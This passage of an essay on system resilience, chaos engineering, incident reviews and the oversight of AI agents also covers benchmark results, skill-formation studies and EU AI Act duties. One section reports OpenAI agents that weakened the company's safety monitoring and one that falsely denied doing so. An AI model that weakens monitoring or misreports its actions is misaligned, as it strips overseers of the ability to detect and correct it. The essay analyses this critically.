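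Woods describes three ways adaptation fails. A system may run out of responses as problems multiply, as AWS's server managers did. Groups may work at cross-purposes, each meeting its own goals while making things harder for the others, rather like the players in the beer game. Or people may stick to an approach after new evidence counts against it. Woods's example is that before the space shuttle Columbia was lost, NASA discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

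The theory is easier to apply after an event than before it. An analyst can always conclude that a system that collapsed had too little extensibility and that one that survived had enough. Measuring saturation avoids this circularity only if somebody does it in advance, and it requires an estimate of future demands, which people lack for an unanticipated event. Woods relies mainly on case studies, from hospitals, the military and internet companies among others, and has acknowledged that the proto-theorems need more testing.

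### Causing failures on purpose

Woods (2018) stresses in a later guide that the ability to revise a plan has to exist before people need it, so companies try to build it in advance. One method is to deliberately break part of a working system and watch what happens. Netflix pioneered this practice, now known as chaos engineering, in 2008, according to *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024).

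Engineers first choose a measurement of normal service, such as the number of video streams that start each second. They predict how a fault, such as the loss of a server, will change it. Then they cause the fault, usually on a small part of the system and with a way to reverse it quickly, and compare the result with the prediction. If the prediction was wrong, they discover a gap in their mental model while they are alert and can undo the damage.

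As with Bainbridge's simulators, engineers can only cause faults that they have thought of. But they don't have to foresee the consequences, because the real system produces them. Somebody who slowed Logstash down would not have needed to remember the keystroke recorder. Combinations of faults are harder to cover. With 100 possible faults and ten tests a day, engineers could try every fault in 10 days, but every pair would take about 16 months and every group of three about 44 years. The AWS failure also depended on the exact timing of two programs, so engineers might have run many tests without triggering it.

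Practitioners disagree about whether to run these tests on the live system. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 articles and blog posts. Some recommend the live system because a test copy never has quite the same traffic, while others prefer a copy because it keeps customers safe. Only ten of the 50 discussed communication and collaboration between teams as part of the practice. Most of the advice is about making the software more robust, which may do little for people's ability to improvise.

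To show that chaos engineering works, researchers would need to compare later outages at companies that use it with those at similar companies that don't. The two reviews contain mostly other kinds of evidence. Fossati and colleagues drew 32 of their 50 sources from vendors' websites. Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 96 academic and industry sources and found that the academic papers most often proposed a new technique or tool, typically without testing it fully. The measurements they describe, such as a response time that rose from 18 to 27 milliseconds when engineers shut down parts of a system, show how a system behaves during a test, but not whether it fails less often afterwards or whether its engineers understand it better.

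### Learning from incidents

Companies also try to learn from unplanned failures. After an incident, one or two experienced people usually collect the logs and chat records, interview those involved and present a timeline at a meeting that lasts about an hour. Attendance can range from five people to more than 50. The workshop participants all considered these reviews essential, and one observed that the reviews repeatedly show engineers that the system works differently from how they thought it did.

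But the SNAFUcatchers found "no consensus" about what makes reviews work. The participants' approval is weak evidence, since people who run reviews have reason to think them useful. The evidence would be stronger if engineers who attended a review then predicted the system's behaviour better or resolved later incidents faster.

Several common habits probably limit what people learn from reviews. Reviews concentrate on technical details and rarely consider staffing or pressure from management. Companies often call reviews blameless, but the SNAFUcatchers think "sanctionless" is more accurate, because people still get the blame even if nobody punishes them. The most expensive failures offer the most to learn, but their reviews may become staged events where speakers avoid sensitive topics.

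The results also tend to reach only the people who attended. Some companies keep libraries of past reviews, but few employees read them, and other companies usually learn even less. AWS commits to publishing a summary after any event that broadly and significantly affects customers, and to keeping it available for at least five years. Outsiders can therefore learn about a collision like the one over the address record, but such summaries include little about how people diagnosed the problem, which other engineers would need to know to improvise better.

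### The case for simplifying

A rival approach is to reduce how much people need to understand. Perrow wanted dangerous systems to have fewer complex interactions, and Leveson's colleagues recommended removing unnecessary complexity. But it is hard to decide what is unnecessary. Alderson argues that much of a system's complexity comes from features that protect it rather than from its basic function. A car can run without anti-skid brakes, traction control or airbags, but it is less safe. Yet protective features can create new weaknesses, as AWS's three copies of the updating program did. A single copy could not have collided with another, but its failure would have stopped the updates.

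Sometimes engineers can remove a harmful link and keep most of the benefit. They could have set the keystroke recorder to discard its records when the log was full, so that commands never had to wait, but this would have left gaps in the records the company kept for auditors. AWS switched off the software that updates the address records worldwide until it could fix the fault, but it mostly chose to add protections. It planned a limit on how much equipment the health checks could remove, better control of incoming work and more tests of recovery.

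AWS's customers faced a similar choice. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage led to debates about using several regions or leaving public cloud services altogether. A second region offers protection, and customers with copies of their database in other regions could still reach them. But a second region also adds more machines and delays in keeping the copies consistent. The regions were not fully independent. During the first hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, another AWS database, could not run queries in any region because a defect made it check their credentials in the region that had failed. A company could discover such a link by cutting off one region in a planned test, but the test would risk disrupting its own service.

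## Operating AI agents and AI-written software, 2023 to 2026

AI agents, programs that choose their own steps towards a goal, can respond to situations their designers never considered. This weakens one part of the argument about operators, that people have to improvise when an event falls outside every procedure because machines can only carry out what somebody wrote in advance. Agents may strengthen the other part, that systems grow and change until an operator's mental model covers only a small share of what can happen, since people who leave the work to AI get less practice at it.

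### Designs for events nobody foresaw

Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that engineers can't list everything a driverless car or delivery robot will meet, yet the machine has to respond acceptably the first time it meets something new. People will invent new objects after the machine goes into service, buyers will use it in places its developers never saw, and unlikely events will happen together.

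Their proposals mostly imitate what people do. A machine could follow general rules, such as slowing down when it can't understand what is happening. It could also investigate. A delivery vehicle that finds a large unknown object in its path might look for similar images online, nudge the object, and push it aside if it turns out to be an empty box. A machine could also copy others. During the 2011 tsunami in Japan, some of the drivers who turned round had probably not seen the wave, only other cars turning.

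These were design ideas rather than test results. The general rules don't solve the problem, because a rule such as "When sensing danger, get away" is still a procedure and fails if the machine doesn't recognise the danger. Investigating is different because it lets the machine learn something its designers didn't know.

### A test without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests this ability with puzzle games made of coloured shapes. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can use up to five keys, click on a square and sometimes undo a move. They have to work out what the moves do and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games used for official scores are private and deliberately unlike the public ones.

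Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them completed. A model's score for a level depends on how many moves it needs compared with a typical successful person:

score = (person's moves ÷ model's moves)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as the person scores 25 percent. The foundation caps the ratio at 1.15. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the total.

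In March 2026, four leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, using five times as many moves as a person, would score about 0.27 percent (1/25 × 1/15), so a score in this range doesn't mean that a model won one game in several hundred. The scores then rose very quickly.

| Date | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
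| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four | 0.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only what it writes in its notes. The adapted set-up uses OpenAI's own system, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, stresses that the 100 percent result required the adapted set-up.

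According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the September model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels in the adapted set-up, and about half as many on average. Its notes listed where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make in what order. In a separate run where it could write programs, it wrote one to find its way through a maze, others when guards and patrols appeared, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. This agrees with the theorems that artificial agents need a model of their surroundings to succeed at many different goals.

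Some machines can now do more than execute what their designers foresaw. An AI model can enter an unfamiliar setting, learn how it works and devise a response, sometimes more efficiently than a person.

### From puzzle games to power stations

A reactor or a power grid is harder to operate than these games. The games pause between moves, but in Spain's 2025 blackout nobody could have acted in time once the final chain of disconnections began. Players learn the basic moves on an easy first level, whereas an accident may be the first time anyone sees a plant behave that way. Players can also see everything they need to solve the game, but the instruments at Three Mile Island did not show operators everything they needed.

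The biggest difference is that mistakes made while learning a game do little harm. A player learns what a button does by pressing it, and a bad press may waste a few moves or lose a life in the game. A player that needs half as many moves as a person is impressive, but some of its moves are still experiments, and a reactor crew can't experiment by stopping the emergency pumps to see what happens.

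ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but says the key question, how robust the ability is, remains open.

Software is more like the games than a reactor is, since engineers can often undo a repair or try it on a copy of the system first. So the test results are better evidence that AI can improvise a website repair than that it can handle a new kind of accident in a plant. Even for websites, the results don't show how often an agent would make an outage worse.

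### Endsley's ironies of artificial intelligence

If machines can improvise, operators' understanding matters less in some emergencies. But somebody still has to decide what an agent may do and notice when it goes wrong. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people work with automation, extends Bainbridge's argument to this job. She lists five ironies:

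1. AI is still not very intelligent.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people understand it.
3. The more capable it is, the worse people become at making up for its faults.
4. The more intelligent it is, the harder it is to see its limits and biases, and so to know when to use it.
5. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it.

The first is less true now than when Endsley wrote, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and argued that systems of this kind handled new situations poorly. The other four don't depend on that claim, and if they are right, the problems they describe get worse as AI improves.

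The second irony concerns users' mental models of the system. A pilot puzzled by a flight computer could in principle ask an engineer which rule changed the mode. A system that has learned from data has no explicit list of rules, and even its developers may not know which features of a situation it responds to. Users therefore build their mental models from the behaviour they happen to see. If the system learns something new or its maker updates it, these mental models go out of date without anyone noticing.

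Engineers met a simpler version of this problem decades ago, as *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes. An adaptive controller keeps estimating how a plant responds and adjusts itself to match. While the plant runs steadily, the readings vary too little to keep the estimates accurate, so the estimates slowly drift until the controller makes the plant swing up and down. The swings supply the missing information, the estimates recover and the plant settles again. An operator who doesn't know about this sees a reliable system misbehave and then recover for no visible reason. The controller's estimates drift for much the same reason that Bainbridge's operators lost their mental models, which is that nothing happened to test those models.

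Endsley's third irony is that people often don't know they have lost track of a situation. When they do know, they usually slow down and look for information. A review of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their own awareness were only weakly related to their measured awareness. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 percent thought Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 percent reported more complacency. Both groups could be right, because a driver may see more at some moments and miss more at others. The survey recorded drivers' beliefs and didn't test whether they would have taken over in time.

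### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

Software offers more direct evidence, because researchers can give people the same programming task with and without AI and then test what they know.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They randomly assigned the programmers to work with or without an AI chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4o and could write complete solutions on request. Each participant had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs: a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

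The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 percent of the marks, although Shen and Tamkin report 17 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people in it spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. But all 26 of them finished both programs, compared with 22 of the 26 without AI.

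The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
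| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The methods in the first and last rows look nearly the same while the code is being written, and asking follow-up questions added only a few minutes. However, the groups are tiny and people chose their own methods, so those who asked questions may already have been more interested in learning.

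Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but over half had at least seven years of coding experience. The people without AI scored higher at every level of experience. This is good evidence that AI can interfere with learning something new. The session lasted about an hour, which is too short to test whether people forget what they already know.

### How well people know their own AI-written code

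An operator also needs to know a particular system, which is different from knowing a library. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

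Students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements than those who used the chatbot, but did much worse on questions about what was in their code and what it did. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did slightly better than the chatbot users, but only because they started from better programs. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

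With the agent, beginners submitted code as accurate as the more skilled students' code but understood less of it. A manager who judged only the finished websites would have missed this. Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time understood more than those who let changes through automatically, but less than the average chatbot user. Most students preferred the agent anyway. One admitted to rarely reviewing its changes, despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

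The students saw only short extracts of their code while answering the questions, so the test partly measured memory. An engineer repairing a fault, by contrast, can open the file. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) avoided this problem by letting people read the code while they searched it for errors.

The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short program alone and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

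| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Average time spent writing | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |

Participants knew AI-written code less well than their own but much better than a stranger's. Using AI saved ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching, but participants also missed 20 percent of the errors instead of 11.5 percent. Ten said they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one called this "a problem for my future self". Each task involved a single short function, and several participants expected the gap between AI-written code and their own to grow with larger programs.

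The participants' ratings of their own understanding roughly matched how quickly they found errors, which is more encouraging than the findings in Endsley's review. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings thought they understood both pieces of code equally well.

The time saved may matter more than the gap itself. The participants wrote code 1.7 times as fast with AI. The engineer in the earlier example could study five components a day and keep up with 200, because each stayed the same for 40 days. If colleagues use AI to change everything 1.7 times as often, each component stays the same for about 24 days, and the engineer can keep up with only about 118, even with the same memory and skill at reading code. This is only a calculation, because nobody in these experiments ran a large system for months, and real teams may spend the saved time on something else.

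### When an agent and its operator read an instruction differently

Operators of AI agents also have to predict how an agent will interpret an instruction. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing this. OpenAI suggested a possible harmless cause, that an agent had persisted too hard with its task, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

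In Leveson's terms, the operators' model of the agent no longer matched the agent. Waymo's honking taxis also surprised their owner, but they followed a rule that anyone could look up. No such rule existed for these agents, and even the company that built them couldn't explain their actions. The agents had also interfered with monitoring, the feedback that lets people discover that their model is wrong, and the false denial could have misled anyone who asked.

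Two cases don't show how often this happens, and OpenAI did detect them. But greater ability doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one reviewer's judgement, GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The model can infer the unstated goals of unfamiliar games, but a game has one correct goal and makes it clear when the player has won. An operator's instruction leaves out most of what the operator takes for granted, and the agent may get no signal that it has misunderstood.

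### Can AI restore the operator's grasp?

AI might also help people understand systems that have become too complex for them to follow. On the assumptions above, an agent that could study 500 components a day would keep up with 20,000 that change every 40 days. In the Logstash incident, engineers took a long time to consider a cause so far from the slow server. An agent that had traced every connection might have suggested it within minutes.

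However, the agent would need to understand the system, and *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) finds that coding agents can struggle to understand code. Even an agent that repairs outages well may restore service without teaching anyone anything. If it handles every ordinary outage, engineers lose the incidents they used to learn from and are left with the outages the agent couldn't solve.

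The agent can explain its diagnosis, which helps if the explanation is right. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a simulated household robot that explained its failures in plain language, for example that an object was too far away to reach. The explanations were right about 90 percent of the time and helped inexperienced users correct the failures. But Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a system that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading reason.

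An average accuracy of 90 percent can also hide where an agent makes its mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company has 95 familiar outages and 5 unfamiliar ones, and its agent correctly explains 90 of the familiar outages and 1 of the unfamiliar ones. Engineers learn to trust the agent because it is right in 91 of 100 cases, but it is wrong in four of the five cases where they most need help. To find its real figures, a company would have to record the agent's accuracy on unfamiliar outages separately.

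A fluent explanation may not describe how the agent reached its answer. Williams and Yampolskiy compare this with patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. The left hemisphere confidently invented reasons for actions that the right had started. The ARC-AGI-3 results raise a related difficulty. The model did best when it could retain reasoning that the testers couldn't see, and its visible notes were precise but full of private shorthand, such as "L8: hub q2".

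Endsley adds that methods for explaining AI have often helped developers more than users, and that users' wrong pictures of an AI system tend to persist. In a fast-moving emergency, operators have no time to study an explanation. She recommends displays that continuously show what the system has detected, what it predicts will happen and how well it can handle the current situation.

Operators can sometimes test an agent's conclusion without following its reasoning. If an agent blames Logstash for the slow server, an engineer can stop Logstash and see whether the commands speed up. At Three Mile Island, the crew could have tested advice that the relief valve was open almost as easily, by closing the backup valve. They would have found it harder to accept advice to leave the emergency pumps running, since they believed too much water was dangerous. An agent's explanations are therefore most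 useful where a wrong one does little harm, and operators most need their own understanding where they can't safely try the advice.

People can also use AI to learn. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who asked the AI about concepts, or about the code it had just given them, did far better on the quiz than those who had it do the work. An on-call engineer could ask similar questions after an outage, though a busy company may not give them the time.

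### A legal duty to understand

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that operators can understand them well enough to oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An ordinary coding assistant is usually not considered high-risk, even if engineers use it to write software for a power company.

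The overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and notice anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. The Act requires all this only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

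These duties were due to apply to the uses just listed from 2 August 2026, but amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the amendments moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Operators have to know what an AI system can and can't do, but they don't have to understand how it works inside, which would be impossible for many current systems. A company could meet this requirement reasonably well for a system that does one job, rarely changes and has been thoroughly tested. It is much harder to meet for a general agent that can devise new responses, because even its developers don't have a full list of its limits.

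The duty to notice unexpected performance is even harder to meet, because an overseer has to know what to expect. In the programming experiments, people looking for errors missed a fifth of those planted in short pieces of code that they had produced with AI minutes earlier. An overseer in a control room has a larger system to watch and may wait months for a fault.

A stop control is easier to provide, but it helps only if stopping is safe and there is time to do it. Cutting off an AI system that is balancing a power grid could cause a blackout unless something else can take over immediately.

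A company could test whether its overseers meet the standard by planting faults in the AI's output during simulator sessions and counting how many they catch. Article 14 does not require such a test. A training certificate issued without one shows that an overseer attended a course, but not that they would notice a fault.
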